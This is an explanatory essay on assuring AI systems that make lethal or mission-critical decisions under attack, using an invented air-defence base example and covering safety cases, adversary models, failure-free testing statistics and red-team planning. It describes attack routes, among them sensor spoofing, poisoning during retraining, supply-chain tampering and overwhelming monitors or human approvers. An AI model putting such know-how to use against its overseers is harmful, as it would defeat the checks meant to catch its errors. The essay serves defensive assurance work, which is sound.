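# Assurance for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions under attack

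## What assurance means when someone is trying to make the system fail

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, based on evidence others can check. Engineers look for it before people trust their lives to a reactor, an airliner or a railway signal. They now look for it in artificial intelligence (AI) too, including AI systems that may receive authority over decisions that can kill people, start or widen a conflict, or make a mission fail. An opponent would often benefit if such a system failed, and may feed it false inputs or study how it decides. Whoever grants the authority has to judge whether the evidence would still be valid under these attacks and, if not, how much authority the system can still have.

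The property has to be stated because evidence can only bear on a definite claim. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) note in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* that a claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. Engineers therefore break it into narrower claims until evidence bears directly on each one.

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an introductory guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), divides this evidence into two main kinds. Process evidence covers how the developers worked and whether they followed the method they claim. Product evidence comes chiefly from testing and using the system. Testers should also look for negative evidence by trying to make the system misbehave, and if they find none, they probably have not looked hard enough. Even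 thorough evidence can only give confidence and cannot guarantee how the system will behave.

Verification and validation produce much of the evidence. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification describes what is needed. Suppose a driverless car's specification requires it to stop whenever its camera fails. A car that does so passes verification, even if it stops on a level crossing. Only validation could have caught that error in the specification.

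The amount of evidence needed depends on exposure and on risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with its consequences. A handful of machines used briefly need less assurance than thousands used for years. Beyond that rule of thumb, Dstl treats the question of how much evidence is enough as unanswered.

### Where the practice comes from

The practice of arguing in writing that a system is safe, and having someone else challenge the argument, grew out of industrial disasters. In 1957 a plutonium production reactor caught fire at Windscale, in the north of England. The fire led to the UK's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first safety cases to the same industry in 1965. A safety case is an assurance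 case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, with its assumptions written down. The claim is that the system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment", in the words of a British defence standard cited in the paper.

Safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves the means to the operator. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an offshore safety regulator, contrasts two British rules from the 1960s. One forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The other required factory owners to fence every dangerous part of machinery securely, without specifying how. A safety case extends the second approach. The operator, who knows the plant best, identifies the hazards and describes the controls,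 and an independent regulator with the power to stop the activity challenges the account. Once the regulator accepts the case, running the plant in any other way is an offence.

Other industries adopted the method, usually after fatal disasters of their own. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and there was a chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy in 1976. By 1984 British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write safety reports. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. Railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

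The record of safety cases is mixed. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator who noticed, while preparing its case, that long runs of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. He thinks most of the benefit comes from preparing the case and much less from the document. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that we lack robust evidence that they are effective as a form of regulation. Industries adopt them largely because the idea looks sound.

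The best-known failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. In September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, later described his findings in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The defence ministry had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the manufacturers, who concluded in it that the aircraft was safe. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing it, and few of them knew it existed. About 40 per cent of the risks in it, including the fatal one, remained open or without proper mitigation. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety" and pointed out that the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry had heard much the same about railways,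 where auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good. He still wanted to keep the method, but to rename it a "risk case" so that its writers would argue that they control the risks instead of assuming that the system is safe.

Machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from examples, is the latest field to adopt the method. Bloomfield and colleagues sketched a case covering an experimental autonomous vehicle, from its place in society down to its image-recognition software. Habli and colleagues distinguish such cases, written for a known system in a known setting, from newer ones for the most capable general-purpose models, which mostly address whether a model has dangerous abilities regardless of where it is used. They want a single argument that covers both the model and the system around it. *A Framework for the Assurance of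 AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it while the system is in service.

### Why learned components strain it

In conventional software, someone writes what the system should do, engineers turn that into more exact requirements, and programmers turn those into code. A reviewer can trace any requirement to the lines that implement it, test those lines, and combine the results into a claim about the whole system.

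A learned component breaks that chain. Its developers choose a set of examples and a loss function, which scores how bad each wrong answer is. A training procedure then adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples well. Much of the requirement is therefore contained in the data. "Slow down when approaching an obstacle" may exist only as many recordings of cars slowing down, with no corresponding line of code. The problem is worst in perception. Nobody has written down exactly which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian, so there is no specification to verify the component against. Failed tests are also less helpful, because they seldom show the developers what to change.

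A good score on a test set gives confidence about inputs like those in the set. In use, the component also receives different inputs, and Dstl warns that it is not always easy to tell whether a new input is close enough to the training data for the component to be trusted with it. Developers cannot solve this by listing the inputs in advance, because there are far too many and some depend on events nobody has foreseen.

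Frequent updates make the assurance evidence out of date. Any change to the data, the algorithm or the computing hardware requires new tests. Even moving a trained model onto the smaller computer inside a vehicle can change its outputs, because that computer may store numbers less precisely. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, adds that future autonomous systems will have to keep adapting in the field, which makes them harder to assure than a fixed model. Existing certification schemes assume deterministic systems, in which the same input always gives the same output.

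### What an adversary changes

Security differs from safety in that it deals with deliberate harm rather than accidents. Nimrod XV230 caught fire over a war zone, but its loss was an accident because nobody had deliberately directed fuel onto the pipe. If someone had known about that pipe and been able to make the fuel leak, the same defect would have been a security problem, and a much more urgent one.

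Let F be the set of inputs on which a system fails, and let P be its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use. Without an attacker, the chance that a given decision fails is P(F), the total probability of the inputs in F. Ordinary testing tries to estimate this probability, which might be one in a million.

If an opponent can choose the input and finds one member of F, the system is certain to fail on it, regardless of the one-in-a-million figure. He can present the same input again tomorrow, or to every other copy of the model, until somebody notices and repairs the fault. Because failures are now sought out and repeated rather than met by chance, the evidence has to address whether an opponent with a given amount of access, knowledge and money could find a member of F and deliver it.

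Suppose a driverless car is sensibly designed to give way to anyone who steps into the road. During trials, a pedestrian occasionally steps out, the car waits a few seconds, and the trial report describes the car as safe, with a small loss of time. Then some teenagers discover that putting a foot off the kerb will stop the car, and they do it every afternoon. A thief could use the same trick to hold a delivery van in place. The car has not malfunctioned and would pass verification again, but the trial results depended on an unstated assumption that people step out only when they want to cross, which no longer holds. Dstl makes the general point that opponents could easily exploit a purely "benevolent" design, one that always gives way, to stop it from doing its job.

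Several familiar kinds of evidence lose value when someone may attack the system. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experience from trials can support a safety claim by itself, especially once security threats are taken into account, and they hold that systems "are not safe if they are not secure". Redundancy also becomes weaker evidence. Two components that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together about once in a million if their failures are independent. But components trained on the same data may share a weakness, and an attacker who finds it defeats both at once. Dstl also distinguishes inputs caused by faults, such as pictures from a broken camera, from inputs caused by an attack. Good results on the first kind do not show that a system can handle the second.

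An attacker may also tamper with the evidence. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) rates the reasoning trace, an AI agent's record of the steps that led to an action, as strong evidence about error and unintended drift. It rates the same trace as worthless against an adversary who controls the component that writes it. These ratings are expert judgement, not measurement, but the logic is hard to dispute.

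Defenders can respond by finding weaknesses first and closing them. An adaptive attacker studies the system and its defences and changes the attack accordingly. Repairing a fuel pipe does not cause a new leak elsewhere, but closing a weakness leads such an attacker to look for another way in.

### From full delegation to bounded containment

If the evidence about a learned component is weaker under attack, the person granting authority can ask for better evidence or grant less authority. Full delegation, at one end of the range of authority, lets the AI system's decisions take effect across the whole task, with no narrower limit enforced. Bounded containment, towards the other end, lets the system decide only within limits enforced by something other than itself, such as a monitor, a cap, a fallback or a human approval.

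Most real arrangements fall somewhere between, and a designer can add limits gradually. The car might go wherever its passenger asks, or only within one district whose boundary a separate controller enforces. The controller might also cap the car's speed and apply the brakes, or a remote operator might have to approve each difficult manoeuvre. Each added limit shifts part of the burden of proof from the learned component to whatever enforces the limit, which is often simple enough for conventional methods to handle. According to Dstl, strong confidence in a traditional monitor reduces the confidence needed in the AI component. The AI component still needs some assurance, because a car that its monitor keeps stopping is of little use, and an attacker who cannot make the car crash may settle for making it stop.

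A limit also restricts only how far the damage can reach. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* rates control over an agent's actions as strong at limiting that reach, provided the control stands between the agent and everything it acts on, but does not extend the rating to abuse inside the limit. An opponent who deceives the speed-capped car can still send it to the wrong address without exceeding the cap. Bounded containment therefore needs evidence that the limit holds under attack and that the worst an attacker could do within it is tolerable.

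The word "autonomous" is not much help in placing a system on this range. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The retired US general David Deptula, quoted in Task & Purpose, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it. This distinction identifies the ends of the range, but it is less useful for a system that proposes targets faster than officers can examine them. Such a system formally supports the chain but may come close to controlling it in practice.

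The choice is pressing because, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised US joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor, and possibly to complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants the new command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts.

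Human monitoring counts as an enforced limit only if the person watching can understand what the system is about to do and stop it in time. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Where they are right, a system with a human monitor is much closer to full delegation than to containment.

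## Describing the decision, the adversary and the harm

To judge how much authority an AI system should have, people first need a written description of what it would decide, who might attack it and what harm its errors would do. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* has developers record the mission, the operating environment, the scope of use, foreseeable misuse, the people with a stake in the system and how humans interact with it before they gather any evidence. Their main claim will be that the system, operating within that scope, achieves its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". Nobody can test this claim until the developers have specified the scope and the unacceptable risks.

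The framework takes most of its risk vocabulary from a US military safety standard. A harm is an undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or the mission. Because damage to the mission counts, an opponent who only stops the system from working still does harm. A hazard is a condition that can lead to a harm.

### The decision

In this invented example, an AI system guards a military base. It receives radar, camera and radio data on every object that approaches by air, and decides whether to engage it, which means firing an interceptor. The system tracks 10,000 objects a year, about 27 a day, nearly all of them birds, airliners, hobby drones or the base's own aircraft. The commander will tolerate one wrong engagement of a friendly or civil aircraft in 100 years. The system will track a million objects in that time, so the tolerated rate is one wrong engagement per million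 objects.

The description begins with the decision and its options. The base system may be able to keep watching, challenge the object by radio, jam a drone's control link, alert an operator or fire. If the description mentions only "defending the base", testers cannot count errors, because they do not know which choices were wrong. The writer also has to settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether a hobbyist's drone counts as a civil aircraft.

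The next step is to identify the people each kind of error would harm. A wrong engagement kills whoever is aboard, and may start a war if the aircraft belongs to a neighbouring state. A missed attack kills people on the base. The one-in-a-million limit covers only wrong engagements, so a system that never fired would meet it. The commander therefore needs a second limit, for hostile objects that get through. Setting this limit per hostile object makes more sense than setting it per year, because the opponent decides how many to send.

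The commander has to choose these numbers, since the framework prescribes no acceptable level of risk. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not recommend one because the acceptable level depends so heavily on the application.

The framework's list of things to document omits an important one, which is whether the act can be undone. An interceptor strike on an airliner cannot be. An unnecessary radio challenge does almost no harm, and jamming a drone is somewhere in between. Holding fire is reversible only until the object is too close to stop. Recording reversibility for each option makes it possible to delegate some options fully and put limits on others.

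The time available determines whether a second sensor or a person can check the decision. A slow drone might leave several minutes and a missile less than one. An opponent can shorten this time by flying the drone or missile low, which delays radar detection. The useful figure is therefore the shortest time an opponent could force on the system, because an average from ordinary traffic will overstate the time available.

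Frequency matters because a small error rate adds up over many decisions and many copies of the system. If 50 bases install the same system and each tolerates one wrong engagement in 100 years, the country should expect one every two years, even without an attacker. The writer should also record how many of the 10,000 tracks come close to a decision to fire. If only a handful do each year, even a long period of trouble-free operation has barely tested that decision.

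The last entry is how well a person would do in the same position under the same attack. The framework does not list this one either, but without it we cannot tell whether refusing the system authority would save lives or lose them. A crew working from the same radar picture would see the same false tracks, although they might also be able to phone civilian air traffic control. A fair comparison should also test people and models against the attacks that work best on each, because different tricks fool them. A printed pattern that confuses an image classifier may do nothing to a human, while a caller who imitates the commander's voice may fool the crew but never reach the classifier.

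### The adversary

"Robust against attack" means little until someone specifies the attacker, and a usable specification covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, budget and reach.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by what the attack violates. An attack on availability stops people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, and an attack on privacy extracts restricted information about the model or its training data. At the base, an opponent might want to exhaust the supply of interceptors, get a drone past the defences, or learn how the system decides so that he can do either later. He might also want the base to shoot down an airliner so that the base's owners take the blame. The commander's tolerance of one such event in 100 years assumes that it would be an accident, but this opponent would be trying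 to cause it.

An adversary may know almost nothing about the system or everything about it. Even an adversary with no access can train a substitute model and design an attack on that. The attack often works on the real system too, because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between categories.

With query access, the opponent can submit inputs and see the answers. Some attacks need the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure comes from attacks on digital classifiers and should not be applied directly to the base, where each query is a flight and the opponent sees only whether the defences react. Still, hobby drones are part of the daily traffic, and three probing flights a day would reach 1,000 within a year.

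An opponent with a captured copy can experiment in private for as long as he likes, and defenders will find this hard to detect. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit research organisation, notes that he can check an attack once on an offline copy and then use it whenever he chooses against many devices running the same model. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study attackers with full knowledge, including knowledge of the defences, mainly to test systems against the worst case. For equipment installed at dozens of bases, it seems prudent to assume that someone will eventually capture a copy.

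Budget covers money, skill and time, as well as how many times the opponent can fail before somebody notices. Reach is what he can access. In the NIST classification, an attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, the source code or the inputs the model receives in use, or may only be able to send queries. The classification also records whether he can set the labels on the training examples he supplies. At the base, anyone with a drone can reach the airspace outside the fence, while far fewer people can reach the company that trains the model. MITRE counts access to the place where sensors collect their data as a form of access to the model, so a drone owner already has some access to the model.

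The two reference works complement each other. NIST's classification relates each attack to what the attacker must control, while ATLAS follows an attack through its stages. NIST's classification leaves out conventional cyberattacks on the computers that run the model, so the writer has to add those from ordinary security work. The July 2026 release of ATLAS groups techniques under 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, and labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. MITRE bases the catalogue on observed attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. A list copied from ATLAS soon goes out of date. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that it now has monthly releases and that one recent project helped add or update more than 45 techniques.

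### Routes of attack

The most familiar route is false sensor data. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state agencies. As Vassilev and colleagues recount, people used masks, deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) and pictures or videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. Such attempts are common, and the figure excludes any that succeeded unnoticed. At a base, an attacker could use decoys and disguises to mislead the model, or aim laser pointers at its cameras. MISP, an open-source project for sharing information about threats, keeps a copy of an ATLAS entry that lists all of these methods.

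Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites built to steal passwords) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. A test programme limited to optimised attacks could miss these cruder ones.

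An opponent can also leave the sensors alone and change what they measure. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) considers a mobile phone network in which a learned controller manages the load on each cell, relying partly on reports from handsets. An opponent who owns some of the handsets can create real congestion or poor reception, and the handsets then report it truthfully. Authentication cannot catch this, because the messages are unaltered and come from genuine devices. The teenagers who stop a driverless car by putting a foot off the kerb are also changing what the sensors measure.

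Al-Eryani argues that a monitor with a safe fallback contains this truthful attacker, because the monitor still measures the network's real condition. (His theorem on corrupted measurements concerns a different attacker, who falsifies the readings.) The argument is sound for a network, where an overload is a problem whatever caused it, but it is harder to apply to the base. Suppose an opponent jams an airliner's navigation and radio, so that it strays towards the base and does not answer. Every sensor accurately reports a large, silent aircraft approaching. Engaging it would be wrong because it carries passengers and was led off course, and the radar measures neither fact.

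Some attacks begin during training, either before the system enters service or when it is retrained. Factories and utilities use learned detectors to spot cyberattacks on their industrial controls, and often retrain them on recent data because equipment behaves differently as it ages. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal and later misses the real attack. If the base retrains its system on its own recordings every few months, an opponent could fly harmless drones along an odd route until the system learns to treat that route as normal.

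An attacker may also get in through suppliers, by tampering with a software library that the developers use or with the model file they download. In July 2026 MITRE added a technique for generative models that checking the model's weights would not reveal. The attacker alters only the instructions packaged with the weights. These instructions control how the software presents each request to the model.

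Other opponents learn the decision rule and then exploit it. Researchers trained a copy of the email filter sold by the security company ProofPoint and used it to learn how to get past the real one. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration that led to no known attack. At the base, suppose an opponent works out that the system fires at anything fast, low and silent within a certain distance. He could send cheap drones that fit the rule until the interceptors run out, or fly a valuable drone in a way that just avoids meeting the rule. In both cases the system applies its rule correctly, so a test that counts only misclassified objects would miss the attack.

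The opponent may instead attack the monitor or the people meant to catch the system's mistakes. Al-Eryani writes mainly about an attack on the monitor, which is useless as a safeguard if it relies on readings the opponent controls. One ATLAS technique targets the people by flooding a system with junk data, so that analysts waste time on false detections, or by flooding an AI agent with minor actions that each need human approval. Attackers can also use deepfakes to impersonate someone the staff trust. MITRE cites a case in which the engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million to a deepfaked chief financial officer.

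MITRE gives that last entry, deepfake-assisted phishing, the maturity label "feasible", the same label as for the flood of junk data, although the entry describes extensive campaigns and large losses. Cunningham and Dotter present a filter based on these labels as a way to prioritise threats. The filter is reasonable for deciding what to test first, but using it to exclude threats would remove one that has already cost companies millions.

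### What a poor description does to later work

Every later method takes its targets from the description. Suppose the base's description covers false radar returns and forged identification signals but leaves out the jammed airliner. The testers then build no such case, the engineers prove properties of the model only for the inputs described, the monitor has no rule for a genuine but silent aircraft, and the operators never practise on one. Each team can still do its work competently and report success. When the assurance case combines the reports, their agreement looks like strong evidence, even though they all share the same omission.

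Splitting the work between departments can produce the same gap. In a scenario from the US defence framework, a security team searches a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers that a slightly altered input could make the AI component order an unsafe movement. The two groups also use different terms, since security specialists look for threats and exploits while safety engineers look for hazards and mishaps. A single description that both have to sign would at least show that neither group is responsible for considering the altered input.

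Al-Eryani finds a published case in the security documents of the O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body that writes specifications for mobile networks. Its security group has had AI as a work item since 2024, and the resulting controls protect models and training data from theft and tampering. On his reading, none of them checks whether a control action is correct for the network's actual state. Handsets that truthfully report congestion that someone has caused deliberately would pass every check. He is a single author arguing for his own approach, but he draws a useful distinction between authorisation, which depends on who is acting, and correctness, which depends on the situation.

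No writer will think of everything, and the general catalogues cannot list baits that depend on one base's rules. A practical safeguard is to record what the description leaves out and why. Writing down an assumption, such as "We assume that nobody will jam civil aircraft near the base", lets a pilot or an air traffic controller challenge it. The people who operate and maintain the system should also read the description so that they can challenge its assumptions. Few of the people who operated and maintained Nimrod knew that its safety case existed.

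The description also has to name the version of the system it covers. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Defined Defence* that software-defined platforms allow changes to mission profiles, and even to the logic that enforces rules of engagement, without changing the hardware. After such an update, the base would have the same radar and interceptors, but the system might be making a different decision from the one its commander delegated.

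## What testing can show, with and without an attacker

The base commander will tolerate one wrong engagement per million objects. The simplest way to check a system against that figure is random testing, in which testers draw objects at random from the operational profile, let the system decide about each one, and count its errors. This need not endanger anyone, because the system can run in shadow mode, recording what it would have done while the crew keeps control of the interceptors.

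### Counting failure-free trials

Let p be the probability that the system wrongly engages a randomly drawn object. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance of n objects without a wrong engagement is (1 − p)^n. Suppose the testers see no wrong engagements. A large p would make that result unlikely, so they can rule out every p that would have given it less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the upper limit is

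p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials therefore support a claim of about three failures in a thousand. A claim of one in a million requires about 3 million clean trials, which would take the base 300 years to collect at 10,000 objects a year.

The 95 per cent confidence means that a system worse than one in a million would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. Good systems can also fail. One that only just meets the commander's limit will fail 95 per cent of the time, and one that is ten times better still has about a one-in-four chance of failing. If the testers see one wrong engagement, they need about 4.7 million objects in all to support the same claim.

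Testers could collect data from many bases at once. Fifty bases running the same version in similar traffic would collect 3 million objects in six years. Testers could also stage the close calls directly. If only ten of the 10,000 tracks at each base each year come near a decision to fire, 3 million objects contain 3,000 close calls. Staging only those assumes that the system never fires at the other 9,990 tracks, and that the staged close calls resemble the real ones and come in the same proportions.

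### How far testing alone can go

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would mean observing about 96 deaths over some 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Safer cars would have to be driven even further, because their failures are rarer.

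Aviation sets stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

They also asked whether debugging could solve this problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how much rarer failures become as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, removing six bugs reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

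Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold, because debugging removes the common faults first. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily bad. A cautious tester would therefore start the count again whenever the developers retrain a learned component.

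Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system, and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failure, should give it an even chance of running for another t₀ without failure. After one clean year at the base, this observer would give even odds on a second clean year and only about a 1 per cent chance of a clean century.

The base's target is less demanding. One wrong engagement in 100 years is about one per million hours, within the range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. They also make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. The base detects 27 objects a day, but a computer might replay each recorded or simulated track in a tenth of a second and get through 3 million in three and a half days. The testers would still need 3 million realistic tracks and the right answer for each.

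### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that feasible testing cannot make anyone very confident in a system unless they start with strong beliefs about it. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use such beliefs without exaggerating them. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and revises them as test results arrive. An assessor can rarely justify the whole starting distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that distribution.

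Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. She gives her confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no such system could get. Their theorem then finds, among all the starting distributions that fit these statements, the one that leaves her least confident after the test. When the test is clean, this worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remaining doubt just above the tolerated rate p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Her confidence after n clean trials is at least

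θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao and colleagues set a goal for driverless cars of being 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident before testing that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million failure-free miles, instead of 275 million, to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

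The same formula gives these figures for the base, where the goal is one wrong engagement per 100 million objects and the required confidence is 95 per cent.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean objects needed | Years of the base's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 519 |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 297 |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 75 |
| 95% | none | 0 |

Someone who is 95 per cent confident at the start, as in the bottom row, does not need the test, so the difficulty is now in justifying her initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems and, above all, on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. At the base, such a subsystem might be an interlock that blocks firing at any aircraft with a filed civil flight plan. A general feeling that the developers are competent would not be enough to justify her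 confidence.

The conservative method also requires far more driving than the classical one once a death has occurred. After one death, supporting a claim of about four deaths per billion miles takes 243 million miles under the classical calculation and 3.9 billion under the conservative one, even if the assessor began 90 per cent confident. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the death rate is lower than the engineering goal.

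Suppose the base's log records two errors but not whether they were wrong engagements or missed attacks. Lumping them together may not be cautious, even if both count against the system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that this can produce more confidence than an analysis that keeps the two kinds apart. In its example with two failures, confidence from the lumped data grew with every clean trial, while under one set of starting beliefs, confidence from the separated data stayed at zero. If the details are lost, Salako and Muhammad advise working through every way the errors could have been split between the two kinds and using the lowest resulting confidence.

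They also examine the assumption that trials are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about it, her guaranteed confidence rises at first as a clean run gets longer, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run may be a sign that conditions have stayed easy. Ten quiet years at a base reveal little about how it would perform under attack, and an opponent who saves his attack for the day it matters will produce exactly that record.

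### When an opponent chooses the inputs

All these results concern P(F), the probability of failure when inputs follow P, the profile that the testers sampled. An attacker replaces P with a different distribution, Q. If Q makes no input more than M times as likely as it was under P, then Q(F) is at most M × P(F). For example, an attacker who can only make certain night flights 100 times more common could raise a failure rate of one in a million to at most one in 10,000. But this limit doesn't protect against an attacker who constructs an input that almost never occurs in ordinary traffic, and Q(F) can then be 1.

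Another theorem from Zhao and colleagues shows how much value old evidence loses in a new setting. Suppose a company's cars have driven their 69 million clean miles in one city and it wants to move them to another. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous, she needs 19 million more miles there. If she is 80 per cent sure, she needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required. At 10 per cent or below, the guaranteed confidence is zero, however far the cars have driven. Zhao and colleagues were thinking of changes in weather and traffic, but a base also changes its setting when it goes from peacetime traffic to facing a determined opponent. It is hard to see how anyone could be even 10 per cent sure that this change does no harm.

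An opponent who captures a copy of the model can also test it. Suppose the model fails on one in 10,000 of the inputs he can present, and he tries 10,000 of those inputs at random. His chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 per cent. At a tenth of a second per try, this takes 17 minutes. With 30,000 tries, his chance is 95 per cent. He can then reuse any failing input he finds, provided he can reproduce it with real objects. A search guided by the model's scores will usually find a failure sooner than random tries.

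The same arithmetic applies to an opponent who searches for failures at random. Suppose the true failure rate over these inputs is one in 10 million, ten times better than the commander asked for. An opponent who runs 30 million random trials still has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. To show that such an opponent has only about a 5 per cent chance, the testers must run about 60 times as many trials as he will, on the inputs he will search, without seeing a failure. They might manage that against someone flying hobby drones past the fence, but probably not against a state with a captured copy and a room full of computers.

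### Adversarial testing as evidence

In adversarial testing, a red team attacks the system with the access and budget set in the test plan. At the base, one team might get a few drones and the public airspace outside the fence. Another might get a copy of the model, 100,000 queries and eight weeks. If both fail, the commander has learned something about opponents with that access and budget, but very little about an opponent with two copies of the model and a year.

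Testers who play the attacker should be able to see the defence. Suppose the engineers add a filter that rejects any track with an impossible acceleration. A team that replays last year's false tracks will report that the filter stops nearly all of them, but a team that has read the filter's code will make false tracks that accelerate just below its threshold. A real opponent may have to find that threshold by trial and error. The test budget would not cover the time this takes, so the team should be shown the threshold.

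The team should also be free to use crude methods, as the makers of the phishing pages did. Many studies of image classifiers allow only changes too small for a person to notice, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that researchers had found no compelling threat that required attackers to stay within that limit. Testers can automate part of the search too, as researchers do when they train opponents against game-playing systems.

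The team should plot its successes against the effort spent, because a single pass or fail doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. Suppose it has 20 objectives, such as getting a drone past the defences from the north, and achieves none in the first 1,000 queries, three by 10,000 and nine by 100,000. If it had stopped at 1,000, it would have reported that the system was secure. The curve is still rising at 100,000, so the team would probably have achieved more with a larger budget. A flat curve is more reassuring, although it can mean that the team has run out of ideas.

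The plan also needs a stopping rule. A clean result is weak evidence if the developer can end the test whenever the results look good. If the team stops after finding one weakness, nobody learns whether there are others. A sensible rule is to use the whole testing budget whatever the results, and to grant a new one after each repair, preferably to different people, since the first team will tend to look where it looked before.

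One successful attack refutes a claim that no opponent with the stated access and budget can succeed. The system may still make fewer than one wrong engagement per million objects in ordinary traffic, when nobody is trying to cause errors, so the assurance case should treat the two claims separately.

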